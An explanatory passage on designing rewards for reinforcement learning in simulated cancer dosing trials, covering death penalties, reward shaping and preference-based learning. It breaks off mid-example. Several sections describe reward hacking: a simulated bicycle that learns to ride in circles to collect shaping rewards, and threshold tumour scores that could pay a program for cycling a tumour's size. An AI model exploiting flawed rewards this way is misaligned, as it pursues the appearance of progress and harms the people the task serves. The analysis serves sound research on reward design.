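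A program can still follow such a rule by using two numbers. Shakerinava and colleagues build on Hausner's 1954 theorem that choices satisfying the other three axioms match the averages of a list of numbers, compared lexicographically. They prove that two numbers are enough when there is a single catastrophic outcome and the doctor's choices among safe lotteries satisfy Continuity. Death receives (−1, 0), and any outcome in which the patient lives receives (0, u), where u is an ordinary score. The average of the first number is then minus the risk of death.

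Suppose one treatment kills 5% of patients and cures 10%, while another kills 5.1% and cures everyone else. With 15 points for a cure, their averages are (−0.050, 1.5) and (−0.051, 14.2). The lexicographic rule picks the first treatment because −0.050 is higher than −0.051, regardless of the large difference in cures. With a penalty of 60, the program would easily choose the second.

Exact ties in the risk of death are rare, so the second number would seldom affect the choice of treatment. In practice the rule would do little more than minimise deaths, which a designer can achieve with a single reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. A program with that reward would ignore toxicity and tumour size except where they affect survival.

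A large finite penalty can also reproduce the lexicographic rule for a limited set of treatments. Suppose any two of them have risks of death that are either identical or at least one percentage point apart, and their averages on the other scores differ by at most 100 points. Any penalty above 10,000 will then always put survival first. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is fixed and the designer knows it. In Zhao's trial, though, doses vary continuously, so two policies can differ in risk by an arbitrarily small amount, and no single penalty is certain to be large enough.

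A designer might soften the rule by ignoring small differences in risk. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an algorithm by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib that gives each objective some slack, and *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) describes a way to learn ordered priorities from comparisons of simulated cancer treatments. But someone has to choose how much slack to allow, which adds another number to the design. Slack can also lead to circular choices when treatments are compared two at a time, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

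Suppose a doctor picks the safer of two treatments when their risks of death differ by more than one percentage point, and otherwise picks the one that cures more patients. Three treatments have risks of 2%, 3% and 4%, and they cure 40%, 50% and 60% of patients, respectively. The doctor prefers the second to the first and the third to the second, because the risks in each pair differ by only one point. But the doctor also prefers the first to the third, because their risks differ by two points. These preferences violate Transitivity, and the doctor has no best treatment.

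### The small risks people accept

Most patients and doctors don't put survival first in this strict sense. A patient who has a hip replaced to relieve pain accepts a small risk of dying from the operation, and the surgeon who recommends it considers that risk worth taking. Under a strictly lexicographic rule, the patient could not even risk the drive to the hospital for the sake of less pain. These choices suggest that patients and doctors already trade the risk of death against other outcomes at a finite rate, which is a strong reply to the view that death needs an infinite penalty. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves write that goals which cannot be traded off may be less common in practice.

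However, people's choices usually reveal a range of possible penalties. Suppose a doctor would accept a 1% risk of death for a cure and refuse a 10% risk, but has no firm view about the risks in between. If a cure scores 15 and no change scores 0, the penalty for death must be between 135 and 1,485. A penalty of 60 is below this range, so the doctor would have good reason to call it too low, even without knowing the right number.

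The designer may need only a range of penalties. The program could learn one policy with a penalty of 135 and another with 1,485. If both recommend nearly the same dose for a patient, the exact penalty hardly matters for that patient. If the doses differ widely, the dose depends on a judgment the doctor hasn't made.

Asking about more risks could narrow the range if the answers are consistent. They may not be, because people sometimes ignore a very small risk instead of weighing it. A patient might accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for a large benefit and also for a trivial one, because the risk feels like zero. A penalty fitted to such answers would be precise but wouldn't describe how the patient thinks about death.

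People may also have different break-even risks without any of them being inconsistent. If one patient would accept a 2% risk of death for a cure and another would accept 20%, the corresponding penalties are 735 and 60, and more careful measurement would not remove the difference. The designer would have to choose whose rate to use or let the reward function vary from patient to patient. Cheng and colleagues' remark that the numbers will always be open to debate applies here, but disagreement about a number doesn't show that no individual has one.

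A doctor might also have no view about the risks between 1% and 10%, even after long reflection. The doctor's judgments then violate Completeness, and a partial order describes them better than any single penalty. This differs from putting survival first, because the doctor still accepts some risks and refuses others.

### Can one number express any goal?

The dispute about −60 is part of a wider argument about the *reward hypothesis*. Richard Sutton worded it in 2004 as the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes this wording and adopts the hypothesis as an assumption. Shakerinava and colleagues cite *Reward is enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, for the view that a single scalar reward is enough to specify goals. They also cite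 a reply by Vamplew and colleagues, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), for the argument that scalar rewards can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical.

These two positions are partly compatible. A correct scalar reward for a goal may exist, but a designer may still choose a different one that leads to unsafe treatment. If a doctor's break-even risk for a cure is 2% and the designer enters −60, the program will accept risks up to ten times as high as the doctor would. Changing the penalty to −735 would correct this error. The theoretical results that follow concern goals for which no value would be right.

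Scoring each action separately limits what a reward can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks no reward based on the current state and action can express what the designer wants. They also give algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists for a given task.

A two-month treatment shows how this can happen. Suppose a doctor approves of a high dose in both months or a low dose in both, but not of switching, and the patient's recorded condition at the second visit is the same after either dose. The two approved plans together contain one high and one low dose in each month, and so do the two plans that switch. Both pairs therefore have the same total reward, so the approved plans cannot both score higher than both of the others. Adding the first dose to the recorded state lets the second month's reward depend on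 it. A scalar reward then works, but the designer has to realise that the first dose was missing from the state.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies conditions under which the hypothesis holds, adding a condition about time to the four axioms for lotteries. Shakerinava and colleagues use a simpler version of this condition with a fixed discount factor. Without discounting, as in Zhao's trial, the condition means that an extra month must add the same value whatever comes after it. A month without side effects must therefore be worth as much before a death as before a recovery. Some patients would disagree, because a good month may matter more to them if it is one of their last.

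Goals with a limit on risk cause a deeper problem. Suppose a hospital wants to cure as many patients as possible, provided that no more than 5% die. One treatment cures 60% and kills 10%, and another cures 10% and kills nobody. The hospital has to prefer the safer treatment, because the other exceeds the limit. Now suppose that a random half of the patients receive no treatment and remain unchanged. If the other half receive the riskier treatment, 30% of all patients are cured and 5% die, which is within the limit. If they receive the safer one, only 5% are cured. The hospital now prefers the riskier treatment, which violates Independence, because mixing both options with the same third one in the same proportion should not change which is preferred.

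If the hospital has to treat everyone, its best policy is to give each treatment to a random half of the patients, which cures 35% and kills exactly 5%. No scalar reward makes this the only best policy. If the penalty for a death is exactly five times the reward for a cure, the two treatments have the same average score, so giving everyone the riskier treatment counts as equally good, even though it kills 10%. At any other penalty, one treatment has a higher average score and the program gives it to everyone. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concludes more generally that no scalar reward maximised on average can represent this kind of goal.

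The same paper explains why having several objectives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis. A fixed formula can combine them into one scalar, and if their relative importance changes with the circumstances, the designer can include those circumstances in the state. A scalar reward can therefore account for both tumour size and toxicity, as long as the doctor is willing to trade one against the other at some rate. A strict priority for survival, a limit on the overall death rate, or a refusal to compare certain outcomes would each rule out a scalar reward.

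*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) treats results like these as a reason to extend reward-based models of learning, while acknowledging their success. For the designer of a cancer trial, the results are useful mainly because they suggest questions to ask doctors, such as whether any risk of death is acceptable for a cure and whether the answer depends on how many other patients have died. If a doctor says that a 2% risk is acceptable but a 3% risk is not, the designer can nearly work out the missing penalty.

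A doctor who can't name a break-even risk may never have thought about it, or may not have one. Joppen and Fürnkranz admit that it is often hard or impossible to tell whether a domain's outcomes are numerical or ordinal by nature. Further questions can help to distinguish the two cases, because a doctor who has a break-even risk but hasn't worked it out should give answers that converge as the questions become more specific.

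## Rewards for tumour shrinkage and for sparing doses

A reward based on survival arrives late. If a patient receives a drug every month for two years and dies in the fourth year, the program gets a single number for judging 24 decisions. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains that a program needs a lot of data to learn from such delayed rewards, because it has to work out which earlier actions led to the result. Designers therefore often add intermediate rewards for signs of progress, such as a shrinking tumour, but these can change which treatment earns the highest total reward.

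Sometimes there is no survival outcome to learn from, so signs of progress have to serve as the goal. This was the case in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy and Clinical Trial Dosing Regimen*, where Yauney and Shah (2018) trained a program to dose simulated patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour.

### Dosing simulated brain tumours

The simulation uses an earlier model by Ribba and colleagues, a set of differential equations based on data from adults with low-grade glioma. The equations calculate the tumour's mean diameter over time from the drug, the timing and strength of the doses, and the patient's parameters. The diameter is the model's only output, so the simulation doesn't include side effects or death.

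Yauney and Shah simulated two treatments. One was temozolomide, a single drug given at most once a month, up to 30 times. The other was PCV, a more toxic combination of three drugs given at most once every six weeks, up to six times. At each opportunity, the program either gave a dose or withheld it, based on the month and the tumour's diameter over the previous ten months. In some experiments it could also give 25%, 50% or 75% of a full dose. In some it chose doses for each of 50 patients separately, while in others it had to give them all the same dose.

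The reward after each decision was:

reward = (old diameter − new diameter) − penalty × dose

A year after the last dosing month, the program also gained ten points for every millimetre the tumour's diameter had shrunk since the start, or lost ten for every millimetre it had grown. The penalty for doses, with a full dose counted as 1, was zero, small (1 point) or large (5 points for temozolomide and 10 for PCV). Yauney and Shah call this penalty "action-derived" because it depends on what the program does, not on what happens to the patient.

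### Shrinkage alone

Without a penalty, the program gave almost every dose it could. When all patients had to receive the same treatment, it gave 29 of the 30 possible doses of temozolomide and all six of PCV. It gained nothing by withholding a dose, because doses in the model help to shrink the tumour and cause no recorded harm.

Yauney and Shah compared the program's regimens with those from real trials, which also gave a full dose at every opportunity. They take the similarity as a sign that tumour diameter is a reasonable proxy for the outcomes the experts cared about. This is weak evidence, because a program rewarded only for shrinkage would dose heavily in this model whatever the experts cared about. The heavy dosing is not reward hacking either, since the program shrank the tumours as intended and the simulated patients had no side effects. With real patients, the same reward would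 not account for side effects, which are the main reason to give lower doses.

### A price on each dose

The penalty makes the program more selective. The table shows the experiments in which all 50 patients received the same full doses or none.

| | Temozolomide doses | Average change in diameter | PCV doses | Average change in diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert regimen | 30 | −62.2% | 6 | −19.3% |
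| No penalty | 29 | −62.2% | 6 | −19.3% |
| Small penalty | 9 | −54.1% | 4 | −13.3% |
| Large penalty | 5 | −46.3% | 3 | −8.1% |

With the large penalty, five doses of temozolomide shrank tumours about three quarters as much as 30 doses did. Halving the number of PCV doses reduced shrinkage by more than half. None of the learned policies shrank tumours more than the expert regimens on average, so their only benefit was using fewer doses. The researchers also tested each policy on the same 50 patients used to train it, so the results don't show how well it would work for new patients.

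Some patients did badly, which the averages don't show. In each of five experiments with a penalty, between one and 14 patients had tumours that grew but would have shrunk under the expert regimen. One patient's tumour grew by 6% under the large temozolomide penalty instead of shrinking by 70%. When the program could treat patients separately and vary the dose, the large penalty reduced the average shrinkage to 7%, compared with 61% under the expert regimen.

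Yauney and Shah chose the penalty sizes after some initial experiments, without using data on side effects. They describe each penalty as the shrinkage needed to make one dose worthwhile, which would be 5 mm for the large temozolomide penalty. That is correct for the monthly reward alone. But the final reward adds another ten points per millimetre, so without discounting, a dose that makes the tumour permanently 1 mm smaller earns 11 points, and a permanent reduction of only 0.45 mm offsets the penalty. The penalty is also the same for a frail patient as for a strong one.

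Under the large penalty of 5 points per dose, the program should have given more drug than it did. It gave one patient two doses, and the tumour shrank from 41.3 mm to 29.4 mm. The expert regimen of 30 doses would have shrunk it to 8.4 mm. The 28 extra doses would have subtracted 140 points, but the extra 21 mm of shrinkage would have added 210 points from the final reward alone. Heavy discounting could explain the choice, because it makes a reward several years away worth very little, but the main text of the paper gives no value for the discount factor. The program may also have failed to find the best policy.

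In another experiment, the researchers limited each patient to ten doses of temozolomide, and the program gave most of them in the first ten months. When all patients had to follow the same schedule, tumours shrank by 40% on average. In a similar group of patients, the nine doses in the table, spread over 27 months, shrank tumours by 54%. The ten-dose limit would have allowed that better schedule, but the program missed it. The doses saved in these experiments therefore can't be attributed to the chosen penalty per dose alone.

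### Guidance that leaves the goal unchanged

Reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning, went wrong in a well-known experiment with a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, rewarded their program for driving towards a goal "but did not punish it for driving away from it". The program learned to drive the bicycle in circles around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. *ELLA* (2021), a paper on learning from language instructions, cites this as reward hacking.

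Klassen gives a simplified example in which every move loses 1 point and the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point per round trip, without limit. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move away from the goal, a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer changed the rewards.

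Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalise this remedy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. When the program moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The theorem states that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: any other added reward that depends on these transitions can make a worse policy come out best in some decision problem, unless the designer knows more about the problem. The converse does not mean that every other added reward will mislead in every problem.

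The proof for a course of T steps is short. In the discounted sum of the added rewards, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains is

γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The potential of the first state is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is best. If the process never ends, the other term shrinks towards zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

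A course of treatment ends in a state that depends on the treatment. Grześ shows that in such cases the designer must set the potential of the final state to zero. In his example, a program chooses between two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000 and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the first is worth 900 and the second 109, so the program picks the state with no real reward. With both potentials set to zero, it picks the state with the reward of 100.

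For a cancer trial that rewards each month of survival, the potential could be an estimate, from past records, of how many months a patient in that condition will live. Suppose there is no discounting and the estimate at the first visit is 14 months. If the estimate at the next visit is 13 months, the program receives 1 for the month lived and 13 − 14 = −1 from the potential, for a total of 0. If a harmful dose has reduced the estimate to 11 months, the total is −2, and the program learns of the harm before the patient dies. The potential at death is zero, so over the whole course the program receives the actual survival time in months minus 14. Even bad estimates would leave the best treatment unchanged, though they might slow learning.

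The theorem preserves the best policy for a goal that the designer has already chosen. Yauney and Shah had no separate goal to preserve, so they distinguish their method from reward shaping. Their monthly reward for shrinkage still has the form of F if there is no discounting and the potential is the negative of the tumour's diameter. A tumour that measures 50, 46, 48 and then 40 mm earns 4, −2 and 8 points, which add up to the total shrinkage of 10 mm. Letting a tumour regrow in order to shrink it again therefore earns nothing extra. But the last potential is not zero, so the monthly rewards still add weight to shrinkage relative to doses. The dose penalty also changes the best policy, as intended.

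### Thresholds that pay for going in circles

The tumour scores in Zhao's 2009 trial are zero for monthly changes smaller than 0.5, so they cannot be written as differences in potential. Suppose a tumour grows from 1.00 to 1.26, then to 1.52, and then shrinks back to 1.00. The two rises of 0.26 score zero, and the fall of 0.52 scores 5 points. Differences in potential would add up to zero, because the tumour ends at its starting size and the trial did not discount rewards.

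If the tumour score were the only reward, a program could repeat this cycle every three months and earn 50 points in 30 months without making the patient any better. The bicycle reward had a cruder version of the same flaw, since it gave points for progress and ignored every loss of progress.

The toxicity score prevents this in the 2009 trial. Tumour size plus toxicity rises every month as long as some tumour remains, so whenever the tumour shrinks by 0.5 or more, toxicity rises by at least 0.5, and the −5 for toxicity cancels the +5 for the tumour. Likewise, whenever toxicity falls enough to earn 5 points, the tumour grows enough to lose them. A patient who still has a tumour therefore cannot earn a positive score in any month.

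After a cure, the tumour can't grow back, and a month without the drug can earn 5 points for lower toxicity if the patient's original tumour was no larger than 1. Toxicity has no lower limit in the model, so withholding the drug earns these points every month, and the program gains nothing by raising toxicity in order to lower it again.

This protection comes from the simulated drug, which raises toxicity by exactly as much as it shrinks the tumour. Suppose it raised toxicity by only half as much, and a patient started with a tumour size of 1.00 and a toxicity of 0.20. Doses of about 0.31, 0.31 and 0.96 would take the tumour through the cycle above. Toxicity would end at about 0.62, but the largest monthly rise would be 0.43, below the threshold. The program would earn 5 points even though the tumour would be back at its original size and the patient would feel worse. This is only a possible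 case of reward hacking, because the calculation shows that the scores would reward the cycle but not that a program would learn it.

Under the original equations, the thresholds also allow a tumour to grow steadily without a monthly penalty. If the patient from the earlier worked example, with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, receives a dose of 0.155 every month, the tumour grows by 0.489 a month and reaches 4.4 after six months, almost three times its original size. Toxicity falls slightly each month. Every monthly score is zero if the patient survives, so only the −60 for death counts against this course. With the hazard constant of −4 from the later papers, the patient would have about a 5% chance of surviving all six months, so a program would still have good reason to avoid the course.

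A designer could replace the thresholds with a score of 10 points per unit of change. A change of 0.5 would still be worth 5 points, and a change that is later reversed would add up to zero. *ELLA* instead gives the bonus for each subtask only once per attempt. In a cancer trial, a single bonus for shrinkage would stop the program from collecting it repeatedly, but would also leave any further shrinkage unrewarded. Neither remedy determines how many points a unit of tumour should be worth compared with a death.

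### A constant added to every month

Patients who live longer receive more monthly rewards, so adding a constant to every reward would change how much an early death lowers the return in the 2009 trial. The table compares the returns of a patient who dies and one who survives all six months, assuming all their other scores are zero.

| Constant added to every month | Death in month 1 | Death in month 3 | Death in month 6 |
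|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 85 lower | 75 lower | 60 lower |
| 0 | 60 lower | 60 lower | 60 lower |
| −5 | 35 lower | 45 lower | 60 lower |
| −15 | 15 higher | 15 lower | 60 lower |

With a constant of −15, a patient who dies in the first month has a higher return than one who survives the trial. The penalty for death is still −60, but each further month of life now lowers the return by 15 points. The effective penalty for an early death therefore depends on the constant the designer adds to each monthly score.

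Researchers have met this problem in other simulated tasks. *DERAIL* (2020) includes a test in which a program can move between two states until time runs out or end the attempt early. Continuing is best if every reward is +1, and stopping is best if every reward is −1. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) warns that earlier work underemphasizes the danger of combining negative rewards with early endings. It mentions two remedies, a penalty for ending early and an "alive bonus" for every step before the end. The −60 in the chemotherapy trial is such a penalty, and the 15 points for each month without a tumour work like an alive bonus, but only for cured patients.

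Patients who still have a tumour get no such bonus, and their monthly scores are never positive. A longer life can therefore lower the return for patients who die during the six months. A patient who dies in the first month scores −60. A patient whose tumour grows for four months, at −5 a month, and who dies in the fifth scores −80. Adding 5 points to every month makes both returns −55. Adding 10 makes them −50 and −30, so the longer life has the higher return.

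A designer who sets only the penalty for death could easily overlook this. But the 2009 trial's results do not suggest that the program learned to hasten deaths, since its policy kept more patients alive than any constant dose.

The constant can be harder to notice when a program learns its rewards from people's comparisons. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that, in the method it studies, adding a constant to every learned score fits the comparisons equally well but can change whether ending early is desirable. One solution it gives is to treat the end as a permanent state with a reward of zero at every step. In a cancer trial, each month after death would then score zero, so the score for a month of illness would have to express whether that month is better or worse than being dead.

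## The same trial with treatment courses compared, not scored

In 2011, Cheng and colleagues reran the simulated chemotherapy trial without a reward function. A year later, Fürnkranz and colleagues published a longer version that added a formal theory and a test of death rates. In both versions, the program learns from comparisons between two courses of treatment that start from the same patient. It needs only a record of which course went better, so nobody has to set the score of −60 or any of the other seven. Researchers call this approach *preference-based reinforcement learning*.

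### When one course beats another

A course that the patient survives beats one in which the patient dies. If the patient dies in both, the two courses are incomparable. If the patient survives both, the program compares the highest toxicity during the six months and the size of the tumour at the end. It applies Pareto dominance, so one course is at least as good as another if it is no worse on either measurement.

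| First course | Second course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survives, in any condition | Dies | First is better |
| Dies in month 1 | Dies in month 6 | Incomparable |
| Survives, peak toxicity 1.0, final tumour 0.5 | Survives, peak toxicity 1.4, final tumour 0.9 | First is better |
| Survives, peak toxicity 1.0, final tumour 0.9 | Survives, peak toxicity 1.4, final tumour 0.5 | Incomparable |

Cheng and colleagues consider this rule more natural than an artificial reward function because it avoids deciding how much of one criterion makes up for another. But a doctor could still question some of the choices in it. Five extra months of life count for nothing if the patient dies anyway. Because only peak toxicity matters, a patient who feels ill for one month counts the same as one who feels equally ill for six. The size of differences doesn't matter either. If one course leaves a far smaller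 tumour but raises peak toxicity by 0.01, the two are incomparable, although few doctors would hesitate to choose the course that leaves the smaller tumour.

### From courses to policies

An order on courses does not by itself determine which policy is better, so Fürnkranz and colleagues use Massey's version of stochastic dominance for partial orders. For each possible course, they take the set of all courses that are at least as good. One policy is preferred to another if, for every such set, it is at least as likely to produce a course in that set.

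They illustrate this with four outcomes, A to D. One policy produces them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and another with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. To give the letters a medical meaning, suppose A is death, B is a cure with severe toxicity, C is a stable tumour in a patient who feels well, and D is a cure in a patient who feels well. Then A is the worst outcome, D is the best, and B and C are incomparable.

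| Outcome | First policy | Second policy | At least as good, first policy | At least as good, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The outcomes at least as good as B are B and D, so the first policy produces one of them with probability 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Its probabilities in the fourth column are never lower than those in the fifth, so it dominates the second policy. A third policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0 and 0.4 would be incomparable with the first, because it is more likely to produce B or D (0.9 against 0.7) but less likely to produce C or D (0.4 against 0.7).

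Under this definition, a policy that kills patients can dominate one that kills nobody when there is only one way to die. Suppose one policy kills 30% of patients and gives the other 70% outcome D, while another gives half its patients B and half C. The first policy has a probability of 0.7 for each of the sets that start from B, C and D, while the second has 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first therefore dominates, because each set starts from a single outcome and the set of all survivors (B, C and D) is not among them.

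The rule for the cancer trial happens to close this gap, because it makes all deaths incomparable with each other. The only courses at least as good as a particular death are then that death itself and every course the patient survives. If neither policy can produce that death, each policy's probability of producing one of these courses is its survival rate, so a policy that dominates the other must have at least as high a survival rate.

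Fürnkranz and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy is preferred to it. Many policies can be optimal in this sense, and so can several doses for the same patient, in which case a doctor would still have to choose among those doses.

The experiment counts how often one dose leads to the better course when the program simulates both, which is a weaker test than dominance. In the earlier example of two treatments, A won about 60% of its pairings with B, although neither dominated the other. Cheng and colleagues had defined a preference between two actions by such winning probabilities from the start. Fürnkranz and colleagues leave open when comparing single actions is enough to find a policy that is optimal overall.

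### Learning an order of doses

The algorithm builds on *approximate policy iteration*, a method by Lagoudakis and Parr. In the original method, the program samples states and tries every action in each one, following its current policy after that action until the end. It runs this simulation, called a *roll-out*, several times for each action. If one action has a significantly higher average return than all the others, the program records it as the correct action for that state. It then trains a classifier on these recorded actions to get a new policy, and starts again.

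The preference-based version compares actions two at a time. In the cancer trial, the program could choose a monthly dose of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0, which makes six pairs of doses. For each pair of doses, it simulated ten pairs of roll-outs from the same state and applied the rule to each. It recorded a preference for one dose if that dose won significantly more often in a *sign test* at the 0.1 level.

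A sign test gives the probability of a count at least this lopsided if each side had an even chance of winning. With ten decisive comparisons, eight wins are enough in a one-sided test and nine in a two-sided test. Neither paper specifies which kind the researchers used. Incomparable pairs normally drop out of a sign test, and then at least four or five decisive comparisons must remain, all won by the same dose.

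From these preferences, the program trained a *label ranker*, which ranks the four doses for a patient based on tumour size and toxicity. It consisted of six logistic regression models, one for each pair of doses, that estimated which dose in the pair was better. Each model's estimate split one vote between its two doses. If the dose of 0.7 got 0.8 of the vote against dose 0.1, 0.6 against dose 0.4, and 0.7 against dose 1.0, its total would be 2.1 votes out of a possible 3. The policy was to give the dose with the most votes. The program repeated the whole procedure until the policy hardly changed, up to a maximum of ten times.

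The label ranker always produces a total order. Even if the rule left two doses incomparable for a patient, the ranker would place one above the other, based on votes from models trained on other patients. It has to choose somehow, because the patient must receive some dose. But the choice between a smaller tumour and milder toxicity then depends on how six logistic regressions generalize from their training data. Nobody can easily inspect that, whereas a doctor could at least read the scores in a reward function.

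Learning from comparisons can also be useful when the rewards are not in dispute. Fürnkranz and colleagues also tested the algorithm on two standard control problems with numerical rewards, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The original method learns nothing from a state where no action is clearly best, while the preference-based method can still learn that the third-best action beats the fifth-best. With nine possible actions in the pole problem, the original method could use 27% of the sampled states, compared with 78% for the preference-based method. As the number of actions grew, the preference-based method succeeded significantly more often than the original.

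The method also needs a simulator, which Fürnkranz and colleagues call a strong prerequisite. The program returns to the same patient in the same condition dozens of times and tries a different dose each time. A hospital can't do this, because each patient gets one course of treatment and no one sees how another would have gone.

### Results in 200 simulated patients

The researchers used 1,000 simulated patients for training, with starting values between 0 and 2 as in the original trial, and 200 new ones for testing. They left out a dose of zero because doctors commonly keep giving some drug to prevent a relapse. In this simulation, however, a tumour never comes back once it has gone, so the minimum dose of 0.1 only slows the patient's recovery.

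They compared the learned policy with the four constant doses and with a policy that chose doses at random. None of these six policies dominated another on average peak toxicity and average final tumour size. This was expected for the constant doses, since a higher dose means a smaller tumour but higher toxicity.

No mixture of constant doses, however, could match the learned policy on both tumour size and toxicity. A hospital that gave half its patients a dose of 0.4 and the other half 0.7 would get averages halfway between the results for those two doses. The *convex hull* contains the results of all such mixtures. The random policy fell inside it, so some mixture of constant doses was better on both measurements. Because the learned policy fell outside, at least one way of weighting tumour size against toxicity must make it better than every constant dose, although someone who cared only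 about the tumour would still choose the maximum dose.

In the 2012 paper, Fürnkranz and colleagues also calculated each patient's chance of surviving the whole treatment and ranked the six policies by it. The learned policy had the best average rank, and its lead was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. This is a better test than the convex hull because it doesn't require weighing toxicity against tumour size. However, the paper gives only ranks, not survival rates, and a policy would rank first whether it raised every patient's chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point or saved a third of them.

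Neither paper compares the new policy with one learned from the −60 and the other scores. The results therefore show that a program can learn sensible doses without a reward function, but not that these doses are better than those it would have learned with one.

### Deaths and side effects in the same count

Cheng and colleagues write that they treat tumour size, wellness and death independently, "without the need to aggregate them in a mathematical way". That is true of the rule for comparing two courses, where no improvement in the tumour can make up for a death, but not of the next step, in which the program counts wins. A pair lost because the patient died counts the same as one lost because of slightly higher toxicity. If one dose loses a single pair through a death and wins nine through milder side effects, the sign test favours it, so the milder side effects have outweighed the death.

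How often this can happen depends on the simulator, in which only death is random. Tumour size and toxicity follow deterministic equations, so if a patient survives two roll-outs with the same first dose and the same policy afterwards, both end with the same measurements. When two doses are compared, every pair of surviving roll-outs therefore gives the same result. Either one dose wins every pair, or all the pairs are equal, or all are incomparable.

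Two treatment courses are usually incomparable if the patient still has a tumour at the end. A higher first dose leads to a smaller tumour but more toxicity, and both differences mostly remain after six months if the later doses are the same. The patient in the earlier worked example has a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. If every dose after the first is 0.4, a first dose of 0.1 leads to a peak toxicity of 0.79 and a final tumour size of 3.05, while a first dose of 1.0 leads to 1.52 and 2.57. Neither course is better on both measures, so the two doses can be ranked only by deaths, and the counting problem can't arise.

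These figures come from the trial's equations with the hazard constant of −4, and neither paper reports them. Such a patient has about an 8% chance of surviving all six months after the low first dose and 5% after the high one, so in about 88% of pairs the patient dies both times. On average, only about one of the ten pairs is decisive, but the sign test needs at least four, so the program would almost never record a preference. The lower dose gives this patient a better chance of survival, but ten pairs of roll-outs are too few to detect the difference.

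The counting problem can arise when the tumour disappears under both doses. The final tumour size is then zero in both courses, so if the patient survives both, the comparison depends only on peak toxicity. Suppose a patient starts with a tumour size of 0.3 and a toxicity of 0.4, and the current policy gives a dose of 0.7 while there is a tumour and 0.1 afterwards. The program compares a first dose of 0.7 with a first dose of 1.0.

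| | First dose 0.7 | First dose 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour disappears in | Month 2 | Month 1 |
| Peak toxicity | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Final tumour size | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of dying within six months | 14.5% | 12.4% |

The larger dose clears the tumour at once, and toxicity starts to fall a month earlier. It causes slightly higher peak toxicity but fewer deaths. The smaller dose wins every pair in which the patient survives under it, about 86% of pairs, and loses only when the patient dies under it and survives under the larger dose. With ten pairs, a one-sided sign test would favour the smaller dose about 87% of the time, and a two-sided test about 63%. The program would usually choose the smaller dose, which lowers peak toxicity by 0.09 but causes two extra deaths per 100 patients.

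In this simulation such cases probably cause few deaths, because the toxicity used to compare survivors also raises the hazard of death. A dose with clearly worse survival will seldom have milder side effects. Death is also so common among the sicker patients that comparisons between two survivors are rare. If two policies each keep 20% of patients alive, the patient survives both courses in 4% of pairs, exactly one in 32% and neither in 64%.

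This protection comes from the simulator, not the counting rule. A drug might kill one patient in ten through a sudden allergic reaction but spare the others the nausea that a safe drug causes. If the two drugs control the tumour equally well, the dangerous one would win about nine comparisons in ten, so the program would prefer it. The staged algorithm by Joppen and Fürnkranz would avoid this because it can compare death rates first.

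### A coded rule in place of a doctor

Both papers motivate their method with feedback from people, such as an expert who says that one action would have been better than another. But in the cancer experiment, a few lines of code made every comparison. Each sampled state required up to 60 comparisons, ten for each of the six pairs of doses. A thousand states would require up to 60,000 in every round of learning, far more than a doctor could judge.

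A doctor could still have helped write the rule, which is easier to discuss than eight scores. It is more natural to ask whether survival should always come before side effects than whether a death should subtract 60 points. But the papers don't mention consulting any doctors, so the experiment doesn't show whether doctors would agree with the rule or with each other. The researchers chose the ranking themselves, as they had chosen the scores. The ranking involves fewer judgments because it leaves many pairs of courses unranked, but the program learns nothing from those pairs.

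### Policies that beat each other in a circle

In a 2014 paper, Busa-Fekete and colleagues applied the winning probability to whole policies. They prefer one policy to another if its courses beat the other's more often than they lose. This rule can fail to produce a winner. The following invented example has three policies with 100 patients each and five possible outcomes, which are, from worst to best, death, worse, unchanged, improved and cured.

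| Policy | Results in 100 patients |
|---|---|
| A | 100 unchanged |
| B | 60 improved, 40 dead |
| C | 40 cured, 60 worse |

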